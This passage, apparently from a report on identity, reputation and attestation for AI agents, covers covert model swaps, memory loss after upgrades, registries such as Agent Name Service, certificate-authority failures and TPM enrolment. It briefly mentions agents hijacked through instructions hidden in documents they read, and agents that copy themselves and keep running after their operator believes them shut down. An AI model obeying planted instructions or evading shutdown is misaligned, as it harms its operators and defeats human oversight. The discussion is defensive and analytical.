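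The operator may not know that the model has been swapped. Many operators rent their models over the internet, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can advertise one model and serve a smaller or altered one under the same name. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that does this for only some requests, which saves money and leaves most answers unchanged. An auditor who sees only the text of the answers must detect the swap without accusing honest providers that run the right model with different settings. *API-TAIL* allows a false alarm rate of at most 10% for each honest provider. The customs agent's buyer would find a swap harder to detect than this auditor would, because it sees only the finished paperwork.

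### What the new model takes from the old one

Kang and colleagues wrote the agent's memory themselves. A working agent's memory comes from its earlier model and carries over some of that model's habits. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents chains of related shopping, travel and web search tasks, changed the model partway through, and gave the new model the full log of the old one's reasoning and actions.

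A model generally did better after taking over from a stronger model and worse after taking over from a weaker one. In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-4B completed about 35 percentage points more of the remaining tasks with a log from the larger Qwen3.5-27B than with its own. The smaller model also mentioned the budget and checked its work more often, as the larger model did.

The effect shrank but persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same pattern of successes and failures on the earlier tasks. Two agents with identical records and the same new model can therefore perform differently because their logs contain different ways of working, and a buyer could not see this difference in the ratings.

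Summarising the log weakened these inherited habits. When Qwen3.5-27B took over from the small model, summarising raised its average score across the three kinds of task from 23.7 to 29.9. When the small model took over from Qwen3.5-27B, summarising cut its score from 28.6 to 14.7. An operator that tidies an agent's memory during an upgrade may therefore change the agent beyond the change made by the new model.

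An agent can also lose facts from its memory when its model is replaced. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, built 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and had a small Llama model and a small Qwen model read each other's memory. When the memory consisted of facts in a fixed format, accuracy barely changed. When it consisted of notes in the model's own words, accuracy rose by 9.91 points in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other, compared with a model reading its own notes. Rewriting the old notes never restored accuracy to 90% of the new model's usual level, but rebuilding them from the original history did in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The customs agent could therefore forget a client's standing instruction when its model is swapped.

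### Change during long sessions

An agent may also change without a new model, as its session grows longer. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, proposed five measures of whether an agent stays the same:

- Identifiability is how often an agent started repeatedly from the same prompt describes itself the same way.
- Continuity is how much it remembers from earlier in a session.
- Consistency is whether it gives similar answers to reworded questions.
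- Persistence is how little its account of itself and its goals changes between sessions.
- Recovery is how far corrections bring it back after a disturbance.

In their tests, agents' descriptions of themselves moved away from the original prompt over repeated exchanges. But Kang and colleagues found that such descriptions are a poor guide to conduct. The persistence score is also hard to compare between agents, because it divides the change from one session to the next by the largest difference between any two of that agent's sessions. With only two sessions, even a trivial change gives a score near zero.

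In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 57 real work sessions, mostly programming. They copied a session at several points, asked each copy a few unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. In one long session, 17 of the 23 models tested moved at least 0.30 points away from their usual assistant manner on a three-point scale. For example, a model that normally denied having preferences might name Python as its favourite.

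The shift appeared early and did not keep growing, and text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. Its size is uncertain, because the average across all 57 sessions was only 0.165 points, and the five judging models the researchers compared gave conflicting results even about its direction. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) initially measured a change in one long-running agent as its context filled up, but later traced it to the repetitive text used as padding. More varied text produced no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens (pieces of words).

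The evidence on model swaps includes broken rules and failed tasks, while that on long sessions is mostly about tone. A buyer who can ask only one question about an agent's history should therefore ask which model did the work.

### How a record parts from whoever earned it

The operator can sell the identifier. ERC-7857, one of the proposed standards that Xia and colleagues list, represents an agent as an NFT, a unique blockchain token that its owner can transfer. If the model and memory come with the token, the agent may work as before until the new owner changes something. If the buyer gets only the name and key, the old record describes a model and memory that the identifier is no longer attached to.

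Such a market would favour fraudsters. In the earlier example, a new agent earns 180 less than an established one over its first 30 days, so an honest newcomer would pay at most 180 for an established record. A fraudster who could take 300 in prepayments and disappear would pay up to that amount. An operator leaving the business no longer needs its reputation, so it may accept the higher bid. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, but that risk would not deter an operator who is leaving.

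Theft of an agent's key is different because the owner usually keeps working, so buyers rate the thief's jobs and the owner's jobs under one identifier. The owner may then be blamed for the thief's work. Chan and colleagues warn that false accusations could fall on people without the money or expertise to show that the ID system had failed. They want everyone who can see an ID to be told when it has been compromised, and they advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone. An attacker can also take control of an agent without stealing its key, by hiding instructions in a document that the agent reads.

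A record can mislead even when nobody sells or steals anything, because several agents may share one wallet, meaning one payment address and its key. Suppose one agent answers 900 port queries correctly while another handles 100 customs jobs and gets half of them wrong. The wallet's score is 95%, but a customs client has only a 50% chance of getting a correct result. What looks like a single agent can have the same problem, since some operators send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.

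### The case for rating the operator

If buyers rate the operator, it cannot escape a bad record by replacing the agent or moving its business to a second agent with a clean record. Gatta and colleagues contrast anonymous agents with sellers on ordinary platforms, which may demand business documents or a verified payment method. Besides a lower rating, a dishonest seller there risks a lawsuit or a ban, and returning after a ban is expensive. If nobody can trace an agent to an accountable person or company, the lower rating may be the main penalty.

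*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, similarly recommends binding each agent to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, which here means the operator. Its example, "manufacturing a trusted counterparty", is a hypothetical Sybil attack in which one agent's many identities vouch for one another, and their praise outweighs any warning from a real customer.

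If the identity system links every agent to a verified principal, the reputation system can detect that all the praise came from one source and disregard it. Reid and colleagues would also give each person at most one root credential and search for groups of accounts that behave alike. They cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, as a sign that people already fabricate identities. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not fraud in itself, but 88 endorsements on such a network may represent one person's opinion.

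Binding an agent's identifier to its operator does not stop separate people from colluding. Nor does it stop one person from setting up several companies, unless whoever verifies operators also checks who owns them. It does little for the customs client, because the operator was the same before and after the swap. A large operator's good reputation could also hide one bad agent among hundreds.

### The case for rating the agent or its version

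A record for a particular version predicts better when a change of model changes the work. It also gives the operator a reason to test an update before releasing it, because buyers can see each version's results separately. But each version starts with little evidence, and if an operator updates its agent every month, a version's record may never become long enough to be useful.

Privacy is another reason not to put the operator's name on every record. Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activities could reveal who is behind it, even if the ID contains no name. Others could track a long-lived ID across services, much as they can use cookies to track people across websites. A database linking IDs to people would attract hackers, and governments could demand access to it. Services might also rank the people behind agents and unfairly turn some away.

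Some agents have no clear operator to rate. A commercial platform can give identifiers to the agents it hosts, but Reid and colleagues note that nobody does this for agents people run themselves, and that nobody can force those people to obtain credentials. They also consider agents that copy themselves and keep running after the operator believes they have been shut down. Penalizing the operator would then punish someone who no longer controls the agent, though it might encourage others to be more careful.

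### Keeping both kinds of record

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers with two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. An identifier can link to past incidents involving the instance, its user or the whole system. They compare this to aviation, where a tail number links to one plane's history and other records cover every plane of that type.

The rules also cover changes to an agent. A new underlying model or further training changes the system part of the identifier, and a retrained system links back to the original. A saved and reloaded session keeps its identifier. If a session splits into two branches, each gets its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. Several instances combined into one agent get a new identifier, which can link to the parts. Users can get around some of these rules by copying an old conversation into a new session by hand. The scheme also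 depends on the companies that host agents, and it leaves the details for self-run agents to later work.

An agent can be linked to its operator without publishing the operator's name. To discount praise from a seller's own agents, a reputation system needs only evidence that the agents share an operator. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different facts to different parties, so that only the authorities might see who the user is. But these links can reveal information even without names. If a competitor can tell which agents belong to the same coffee importer, it may be able to work out what the importer is buying.

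With both kinds of record, the customs client would see 1,000 good jobs under the old version, none under the new one, and how the operator's earlier updates turned out. It could then send a small job first, or give the new version some credit for the old one's work. But this works only if the operator reports the change of model honestly, and an operator that switched to save money may hide the change to keep its perfect score.

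## The issuers who certify agent identities

An issuer's signature saves a buyer's agent from investigating every seller itself. The buyer has to trust the issuer instead, which helps only if issuers are easier to judge than sellers.

### From registration to revocation

Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification that ties each agent to an internet domain name. Suppose the port data seller in Rotterdam owns the domain portdata.example and registers its agent with GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names that runs an ANS registry. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* sets out the process:

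1. The seller submits a description of the agent and the public keys it wants certified.
2. The registry checks that the seller controls the domain. If the seller bought the domain elsewhere, it must put a particular value in the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's address book.
3. The registry returns a server certificate and an identity certificate.
4. New DNS entries tell other agents where to find this one.
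5. The registry adds the registration to a public log, and the agent becomes active.

In the draft protocol *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (2026), the server certificate comes from a public certificate authority, the kind browsers already trust for websites. A private authority issues the identity certificate, which names one version of the agent.

According to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*, when the agent later contacts a buyer, the buyer can check that the registration exists, that nobody has revoked it and that the agent holds the right key. The first version of *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* describes three levels of verification that buyers can choose from. Bronze relies on certificates alone. Silver also compares the certificate with a DNS record, so a forger would have to tamper with both. Gold adds a check of the public log.

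Revoking a certificate is harder than issuing one, because copies are already in circulation. An issuer can publish a list of revoked certificates, but a buyer's agent may not check it. If a thief copies the key behind one of Sharif's three-month passports, anyone who doesn't check the list could accept the thief's messages for up to three months. If a credential lasts only five minutes, the thief has to keep returning to the issuer for a new one, and the issuer can refuse once it learns of the theft.

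ANS also requires a new name whenever an agent's version number changes, according to GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*. The registry revokes the old identity certificate and logs the change. A reputation system could use the log to separate an agent's ratings by version, as the customs client needed, but it would miss any change the operator does not declare.

A change of owner can be just as hard to detect. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) imagines a supplier that buys a procurement agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, writes that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's ownership or software has changed. But a test of domain control would not reveal this sale, because the supplier would control the domain. Comparing the software would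 not reveal it either if the supplier changed only the agent's instructions.

### What an issuer can vouch for

| The issuer vouches for | What it checks | What a cheat needs for another identity | What the buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device | A chip maker's signature | Another chip | Who runs the agent |
| A domain name | Control of the domain | Another domain, or a free name under the same one | Who controls the domain |
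| A company | Business records | Another company | Which of its agents acted |
| A unique person | That the person has not enrolled before | Another person's help | Who the person is, in some schemes |
| An entry in a state register | Official records | Another entry | Whether the agent does good work |

A domain typically costs around $10 a year, and its owner can create any number of names under it for free. An operator could register 400 fake reviewers under one domain, but a reputation system could count them as a single source. Giving each reviewer its own domain would avoid this but cost about $4,000 a year.

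Some issuers want to identify the organisation behind the agent. Identity Digital (2026) announced DNSid, an identifier meant to show who owns an agent even after the agent moves to another platform and receives new credentials. The company argues that existing products check logins and sessions but cannot identify who is accountable.

Checking company records has limits too. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as the well-known payments company. He then obtained a type of website certificate that requires proof of a registered business. Setting up the company cost $100 and the certificate cost $77. The issuer had correctly confirmed that Carroll's company existed, but a customer could easily have mistaken it for the payments company.

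Beyer (2026), in *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, would instead tie each agent to the human who authorised it and record what that human allowed. Proof of personhood is narrower, establishing that an applicant is a human who has not enrolled before, but not necessarily who they are. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises and comparing a code computed from each scan with the codes of earlier applicants.

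This resembles the irreplaceable identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed and has the same weakness, since people can lend or sell theirs. In 2023 sellers in China offered World credentials for $30 or less. At that price, 400 fake reviewers would cost at most $12,000, about three times as much as 400 domains.

States have registers that an agent's identity could build on. Since 2022 China has required companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion to file them with its internet regulator and display the filing number. In 2025 it introduced a voluntary state-issued online identity, which lets people prove to a platform, without giving their name, that the state has verified them. Estonia issues identity cards whose chips can sign documents. An Estonian government task force concluded in 2019 that an AI system's actions count as the actions of the person or public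 body using it, so the existing registers of people and companies cover those who would answer for an agent.

A large company may not want an outside issuer. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying existing standards for identifying programs and granting them access, rather than inventing new protocols. People from firms including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the login company Okta wrote the draft. Its approach suits agents that work inside one company or for its known partners. The coffee importer would still need a reason to trust a company it has never dealt with.

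### One registry and many registrars

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes in detail how a worldwide system of issuers might run. It is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard. Anyone can submit such a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Drake also operates 1id.com, a registrar that would benefit if others adopted the design. He intended the April 2026 version to become a standard, but he seeks only experimental status for the latest version, dated 27 October.

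The design borrows its division of labour from domain names:

- A governance authority sets policy, approves the other organisations and keeps a list of chip makers whose signatures count.
- A single registry operator keeps the master database and makes sure that no accepted chip ever backs two identities.
- Competing registrars examine each agent's evidence, enrol it and issue its credentials.

Every agent receives a permanent identifier made of 20 random consonants. Drake rejects domain names for this purpose because operators lease them, and if an operator stops paying, someone else can take the domain and inherit its reputation. Random consonants also remove any reason to register thousands of identities in the hope of getting an attractive one.

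Drake's October version allows only one registry operator because two independent ones could each accept the same chip, and someone with 100 chips could then have 200 identities. The May version allowed several registries, and any company could run its own under its domain name. It relied on registries to compare chips with one another, or on buyers to notice duplicates. The October version rules out multiple registries to make the limit of one identity per chip easier to enforce.

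The registry operator therefore becomes a single point of failure. Drake proposes keeping encrypted copies of the database in escrow, so that the governance authority can appoint a successor without changing any agent's identifier. A restored copy may be out of date, however, which could let someone enrol a chip that already backs an identity. The new operator must first compare the copy with the registrars' own records, and must stop making changes to the database if it cannot account for every recent change.

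No organisation in the system can erase an identity or reassign it. This protects an honest agent from a hostile registrar, but it also lets a known fraudster keep a valid identifier, so the buyer has to reject that agent based on its record. If malware takes over an agent's computer and signs with the agent's key, the registry will not disable the key on its own initiative. The owner can disable it with a second enrolled key, or permanently retire the identity.

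So far, this separation of powers has mostly not been put into practice. Drake runs 1id.com, a trial version of the registry, a draft website for the governance authority, and two services that accept the credentials. In Drake's April version, the authority would include technology companies, civil society and academia, with governments as observers. The May version barred anyone from issuing identities in the shared registry until that authority existed. The October version allows an interim operator to start before then if it publishes its software, accepts other registrars on objective terms and promises to hand over the role later.

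### Why the registry keeps no scores

Drake's registry stores each agent's identifier, its current registrar, its key history and a fingerprint of each device. The registrar holds whatever else it needed for enrolment, perhaps including the operator's contact details. A relying party receives the identifier and the facts the agent chooses to show it. Public lookups never reveal device fingerprints, device keys or the operator's contact details.

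Other services keep the ratings and file them under the same identifier. The May version compares the registry to "a birth certificate office, not a police department". An issuer that scored behaviour would need to know what each agent did and with whom, and Drake wanted to keep the identity provider from becoming a surveillance system. Keeping ratings separate also lets several services score the same agent differently, so a buyer who distrusts one can consult another.

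*AGTP-TRUST* (2026), another draft, combines the two roles. Its issuer calculates an agent's trust score from inputs such as the agent's history and reputation among peers, then signs the result. A buyer has only one signature to check and cannot accidentally read another agent's score. But if the agents pay the issuer, it has a reason to score them generously, and an agent that disputes its score must argue with the organisation that also controls its identity.

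Drake's registry record does not include the operator, so a reputation system cannot use it to detect that 88 agents praising one another all belong to the same person. Requiring separate chips makes such a group more expensive to create but does not reveal it. Registrars and other services may issue statements about who operates an agent, but the basic system does not require operators to obtain one. A buyer who wants the kind of operator check that Reid and colleagues recommend would have to insist on it.

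The record does include the date an agent last added or disabled a key or changed registrar. A recent change might warn a buyer that someone else has taken it over. But if an operator sold the agent together with its computer, that date would stay the same.

### Taking a record to another issuer

A good record is less useful if it ties an agent to an expensive or unreliable issuer. In Drake's design, an agent changes registrar as follows:

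1. The registry supplies a random challenge that the agent can use only once.
2. The agent signs the challenge together with its own identifier and the name of the new registrar.
3. The registry checks the signature against the key it has on file, then records the new registrar.

The old registrar cannot refuse an agent's move to a new one. An agent can add a lock that requires its registrar to approve such changes, which would slow down a thief who can use the agent's key. The registrar must publish a maximum time for releasing the lock. The agent's identifier stays the same, so the ratings filed under it need no transfer, and the change gives nobody a reason to discount them.

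The May version did recommend that reputation services discount an agent's old record in one case, when the agent moved from a company's own registry to the shared one. The agent received a new identifier, and the old and new records linked to each other. The draft recommended the discount because such a move left more doubt about whether it was the same agent. It did not say how large the discount should be, and the October version dropped it along with the separate registries.

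Even so, other systems may face the same choice, and discounting all old ratings equally could help a bad seller. Suppose a seller has 360 good ratings and 40 bad ones, and a reputation service counts each at half weight after the seller moves. If the seller then earns 200 new good ratings, bad ratings make up 5% of its weighted record, compared with 6.7% if it had earned them without moving. A service could avoid this by discounting only the good ratings, though that would penalise honest sellers for moving.

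An ANS name contains the operator's domain, so an operator that moves to another domain needs a new name for its agent. The old ratings count toward the new name only if the reputation service accepts some proof that both names refer to the same agent. Drake's system should avoid this problem, but the trial registry does not yet support a change of registrar. So far it can only create identities and check whether they exist.

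### What a dishonest or hacked issuer could do

Suppose a fraudster wants 400 reviewers that appear to have separate security chips. A dishonest registrar could sell them 400 identities backed by ordinary software keys and invent a chip fingerprint for each. Fingerprints are hashes, so an invented one looks like any other. The registry would reject duplicates, but it cannot recognise a fingerprint that belongs to no chip. Drake concedes that the central database therefore does not limit the damage a dishonest registrar can do.

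An auditor could ask to see the evidence, but how much this helps depends on the device. For a security token, the registrar can show a statement about the agent's key that traces back to the token's maker and that the registrar could not forge. For a chip built into a computer, the test in the October version relies on a secret shared by the registrar and the chip. The registrar could therefore fake a convincing record of the test, so the auditor would have to run the test with the actual computer.

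A registrar could also assign a real chip to a key that the chip's owner does not control. The owner would discover this when trying to enrol, but the registry never releases an assigned chip. The governance authority could punish the registrar, but that would not give the owner back the use of the chip.

A hacker who steals a registrar's signing key can impersonate the registrar's agents. A buyer checks which registrar is responsible for an agent, then accepts the agent's key from a credential signed by that registrar. The hacker can sign a credential that replaces the agent's key with the hacker's own. Public lookups do not show agents' keys, so they cannot reveal the substitution. The first sign of the impersonation might be complaints about work the real agent never did.

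Checking which registrar is responsible for an agent does limit the damage, because a hacker who breaks into a small registrar gains no power over agents enrolled elsewhere. Web certificates have generally lacked that protection, and the consequences became clear in 2011.

### How web issuers failed

Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and traditionally any of these could issue a valid certificate for any website. In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, to create a certificate for Google's domains, although Google was not a DigiNotar customer. Attackers used the certificate to intercept connections to Google from around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, whose users believed the connections were private.

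DigiNotar discovered the break-in within days and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed this one and did not warn the public. The interception was discovered in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning in Google's Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because Google had built in a list of the legitimate issuers for its own sites, a protection that most websites did not have. Browser makers then stopped accepting any DigiNotar certificates. The Dutch government, which used the certificates for public services, took control of DigiNotar's operations and had to arrange replacements. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

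Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that Google developed after this failure, makes such certificates easier to find. An authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include it. Chrome has required these promises for all new certificates since 2018. Each log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole log. Anyone can use about 30 hashes to confirm that a log of a billion entries contains a particular certificate, and changing an old entry would change the final hash.

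The logs soon helped expose problems at Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. On 14 September 2015 a Symantec brand issued an unauthorised test certificate for google.com. Google found it in the logs and announced the discovery four days later, whereas the DigiNotar certificate had gone unnoticed for about seven weeks.

In 2017 an outside researcher found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Symantec acknowledged 127 improperly issued certificates, while Google argued that weak supervision of Symantec's partners cast doubt on at least 30,000. Chrome withdrew trust from Symantec's old certificates in stages, finishing in October 2018, because there were so many that removing them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements.

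In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, although no break-in had been reported. Google cited a pattern of broken rules and unfulfilled promises to improve. In one case, Entrust had been slow to revoke thousands of certificates that broke a technical rule but posed little immediate danger. Existing certificates continued to work until they expired, so customers had time to find another issuer. By 2024, browser makers had learned to remove unreliable issuers before they caused a disaster, and to do so without abruptly cutting off their customers.

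Public logs still help only if someone reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a popular DNS service. The certificates appeared in public logs, and Cloudflare has its own system for monitoring such logs, but it did not learn of them until September 2025.

ANS can benefit fairly directly from this history. If someone registers a false agent under portdata.example, the company in Rotterdam has a reason to look for its own name in the log and object. But if a registrar invents four hundred reviewers with random identifiers, they impersonate nobody, so there is no victim to search the log for them. The kind of public log that exposed Symantec would therefore do much less against such a registrar. Finding the fake reviewers would require surprise audits, or a reputation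 system that detects when hundreds of well-certified reviewers from one registrar praise the same seller.

Agent identity also has no obvious counterpart to the browser makers, who could punish Symantec because most people reached the web through their software. If a handful of companies supply most buying agents, they may acquire similar power over registrars. Otherwise each buyer's agent needs its own list of acceptable issuers, and a registrar that loses the trust of one may keep selling to the others.

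### Who pays for a failure

The people whose messages attackers intercepted in Iran had not chosen DigiNotar and had no contract with it. Website owners had to replace their DigiNotar certificates, even those issued after proper checks. For certificates that require a check on the company, industry rules let an authority cap its liability, but the cap must be at least $2,000 per certificate for each affected customer or relying party. European Union law is stricter for certain officially approved issuers, which must show that they were not at fault when someone suffers a loss.

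Drake leaves insurance and financial requirements to a separate governance document. If the authority removes a dishonest registrar, agents enrolled there can't obtain new credentials until they move to another registrar. An honest agent that depends on daily sales is therefore harmed by its registrar's misconduct, much as Symantec's customers were. The agent keeps its record but may be unable to use it for a while. An importer that lost money to the fake reviewers might receive nothing, especially if the registrar went bankrupt as DigiNotar did.

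### Gatekeeping, fees and tracking

Whoever approves issuers can also exclude competitors or unpopular operators. Drake would address this by letting many registrars compete and letting agents leave one without its permission. A court order against a registrar could shut down all its credentials, but the affected agents could enrol with a registrar in another country. Agents without special hardware can also join, labelled as using only a software key. Large buyers could still accept only a few registrars or only the strongest kind of hardware.

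ANS depends on the domain name system, so companies that sell domain names have an interest in ANS's success. The Linux Foundation (2026) took over the project in November 2026 with the support of eleven organisations. It's FOSS reports that GoDaddy employees hold three of the first five seats on the project's steering committee. An election must follow within twelve months, after which no company may hold half the seats or more. The project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, says the specifications are still drafts, so the first committee could settle important details before that limit applies.

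Fees could keep out small operators while barely affecting a well-funded fraudster, the problem Friedman and Resnick found with entry fees. Drake requires basic enrolment to be free and expects registrars to earn money from optional services such as memorable names. The non-profit Let's Encrypt issues free certificates on a large scale by automating the test of domain control and relying on sponsors for funding. Checking a company's ownership or auditing a registrar is harder to automate. A registrar that earns nothing from basic enrolments may also be tempted to check them as cheaply as possible.

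Short-lived credentials create a privacy problem. In Drake's design, each credential names the service it is for and has a suggested lifetime of five minutes. An agent that uses one service continuously would have to request a new credential 288 times a day, so its registrar could learn when it was active and on which service. Drake requires registrars to limit the data they keep, but the operator would need an audit to know whether they complied. A three-month passport reveals much less to its issuer, but the response to a stolen key is slower.

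An agent can limit what it reveals to buyers through selective disclosure. The issuer combines each fact about the agent with a different random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To prove that a registered company operates it, the agent reveals only that fact and the random number paired with it. The buyer computes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list. The company's name and address stay hidden. Two buyers who compare their signed lists can still tell that they dealt with the same agent, unless the agent uses a different credential for each buyer.

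This protects the operator's details better than the agent's history. Drake allows an agent to prove it has a security chip without revealing its identifier, but a buyer needs an identifier to look up ratings. An agent that wants credit for 400 satisfied customers therefore has to let the next customer link it to those earlier customers.

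## How hardware attestation ties an agent to a device

A registrar that allows one identity per security chip has to check each applicant's chip over the internet. Since the applicant may be lying, the registrar has to ask for something that only a genuine chip could compute.

### Enrolling with a TPM

Most recent computers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), either a separate security chip or a protected function of the main processor. The TPM generates keys and uses them on request, but it is designed never to release the private ones.

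Each TPM derives an endorsement key from a secret seed stored in the chip, and the chip's maker signs a certificate for the public half of that key. The standard endorsement key can decrypt but not sign, so the agent must sign messages with a second key in the same chip, called an attestation key.

Suppose the port data seller in Rotterdam enrols its agent using a server in its own office. The May version of Drake's draft sets out a procedure along these lines:

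1. The agent reads the maker's certificate from the TPM and has the TPM create an attestation key. It sends the registrar the certificate and a description of the new key. So far the registrar has only the applicant's word that the two belong together.
2. The registrar checks that the certificate comes from an accepted maker. This rules out a software imitation that passes as a physical chip.
3. The registrar hashes the public endorsement key to get the chip's fingerprint, and the registry checks whether that fingerprint already backs an identity. This rules out a second identity from the same chip.
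4. The registrar encrypts a random secret with the public endorsement key and ties it to the description of the attestation key. The TPM decrypts the secret only if it holds the key described, and the agent sends the secret back. This rules out a signing key stored anywhere else.
5. The registrar records the identity and issues a credential for the attestation key. A thief who copies the credential cannot use it without access to the chip.

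The registrar needs the encrypted secret because certificates are not confidential. A fraudster could copy the certificate of someone else's TPM and submit it with a key from an ordinary file, but could not decrypt the secret without that TPM. Even a fraudster who owned the real chip could not pass off a software key as one created inside it. An attestation key's description includes a flag for keys created inside the chip, and a TPM rejects any private key from outside that carries this flag.

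Many TPMs have certified endorsement keys of more than one type, each with its own fingerprint. If registrars accepted different types, one chip could back several identities. Drake's October version therefore accepts only one type, and each chip has exactly one key of that type. The registrar sends the TPM instructions to re-create that key from its seed and then to create the attestation key. Each reply includes a code that only the certified chip could have computed. Drake has tried this method on only four TPMs, and his trial registrar still uses an older method.

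The owner of a TPM can also replace its seed, which produces a new endorsement key. The new key is useless for enrolment unless the maker certifies it, so the limit of one identity per chip depends partly on when makers issue new certificates.

If the seller in Rotterdam retires its agent and sells the server, the next owner cannot use that chip for a new identity, because the registry never releases a registered chip. If the seller forgets to disable the old key before the sale, the next owner can sign as the old agent and benefit from its record.

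An agent whose only device fails loses control of its identity for good. Drake chose this rule because a fraudster could otherwise claim to have lost a device and take over the identity with a new one. To guard against device failure, the operator can enrol a second device under the same identifier and later use it to approve a replacement for the first.

### Security tokens and enclaves

A security token, such as a YubiKey, is simpler to enrol because it can sign a statement that it generated the agent's signing key and will not export it. The registrar traces the statement to the token's maker, reads the token's serial number from it, and sends a fresh challenge for the agent's key to sign. The fingerprint is a hash of the maker's name and the serial number. An operator can move the token to another server and keep the agent's identity, but can just as easily give the token to someone else.

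An enclave, such as Apple's Secure Enclave or Intel's SGX, is a protected area of a device that ordinary software, including the operating system, should not be able to read. Enclaves can protect a key well, but a device's owner can often create more keys, so a key's fingerprint identifies only the key, not the device.

Some platforms also give outside registrars no way to check that a key is in an enclave. Drake's trial registrar uses "trust on first use" for Apple devices. It accepts the first key the agent presents, and later checks only that the agent still has that key. Drake points out that a key in an ordinary file would also pass this check.

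### What software did the machine start?

The fact that a key is in a genuine chip does not show anything about the program that uses the key. People often use "attestation" to cover three different claims, which the table separates.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This key sits in a genuine chip | Enrolment with a TPM or token | Which software uses the key |
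| This machine started known software | A signed record of what it loaded | Whether someone has taken over that software since |
| This model produced this output | A signed report on the program and its model, plus a signature on the output | Whether the output is correct |

Measured boot provides evidence for the middle row. A TPM contains registers that software can add to but cannot overwrite. As the computer starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the TPM, which updates a register:

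*new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)*

Suppose the server's built-in firmware starts a loader, which starts the operating system. If an attacker has altered the loader, its hash changes, and so does every later value in the register. The altered loader cannot restore the expected value afterwards, because only a restart clears the register and finding an input that hashes to that value is infeasible.

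To check the result remotely, a relying party sends a random number, and the TPM signs that number together with the registers' values. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The relying party then compares the values with those that approved software would produce.

Keeping that list of approved values current is laborious because every software update changes them. The method also relies on the first program in the chain, which nothing has measured. If an attacker takes over a program after it has started, the registers stay the same.

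The record normally ends with the operating system, so it covers an agent only if the designer has the computer also measure the agent's program and files. Drake leaves all of this to other services. A buyer who sees that an agent enrolled with a TPM therefore cannot tell from that what the server started.

### Which model produced the answer?

Measured boot describes a whole computer, but a cloud server may run programs for many customers at once. Confidential computing can cover just one of those programs. The processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others) so that the cloud company cannot read it. It also hashes the virtual machine's starting contents and signs a report that includes this hash. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

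A developer could use this to tie an answer to a model as follows:

1. The virtual machine starts with a program that contains the hash of the model's weights and will not load any others.
2. The program generates a signing key in protected memory and puts the key's fingerprint in a free field of the processor's report.
3. The program signs each answer together with the question.
4. The buyer checks the processor's signature on the report, compares the reported hash with the one published for that program, and checks the signature on the answer.

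Hardware attestation could have exposed the customs agent's hidden switch to a cheaper model, because the new model's weights would have a different hash. But unless somebody inspects the program behind the published hash, the buyer learns only that an unfamiliar program is running unaltered. An operator that rents its model cannot produce the evidence alone, because the model runs on another company's machines.

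Large models run on graphics processors, which need their own protected mode. Nvidia released the H100 with this feature in 2023, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were promoting confidential computing for AI by 2024, and Google announced confidential computing for clusters of H100s in May 2025. The graphics processor signs a report about itself, but the virtual machine on the main processor controls what data reaches the graphics processor. The buyer therefore needs valid evidence about both processors and evidence that they belong to the same machine.

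*TDXRay* (2026), a study of attacks on Intel's system, lists Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that publicly rely on confidential computing to run AI models privately, protecting people's questions from whoever runs the servers. The same hardware can be used to show an agent's customers which model did the work, but standards for this are at an early stage. In April, Damodaran (2026) proposed a way for an agent to prove that it runs an authorised model and policy without exposing sensitive data. The proposal, *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity*, was an individual draft set to expire in October.

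### Why good hardware does not mean good conduct

Suppose the seller in Rotterdam publishes its program, runs exactly that program on a genuine chip, and fills its database with invented waiting times. All its signatures and reports will be valid, but the importer will still book the wrong sailing.

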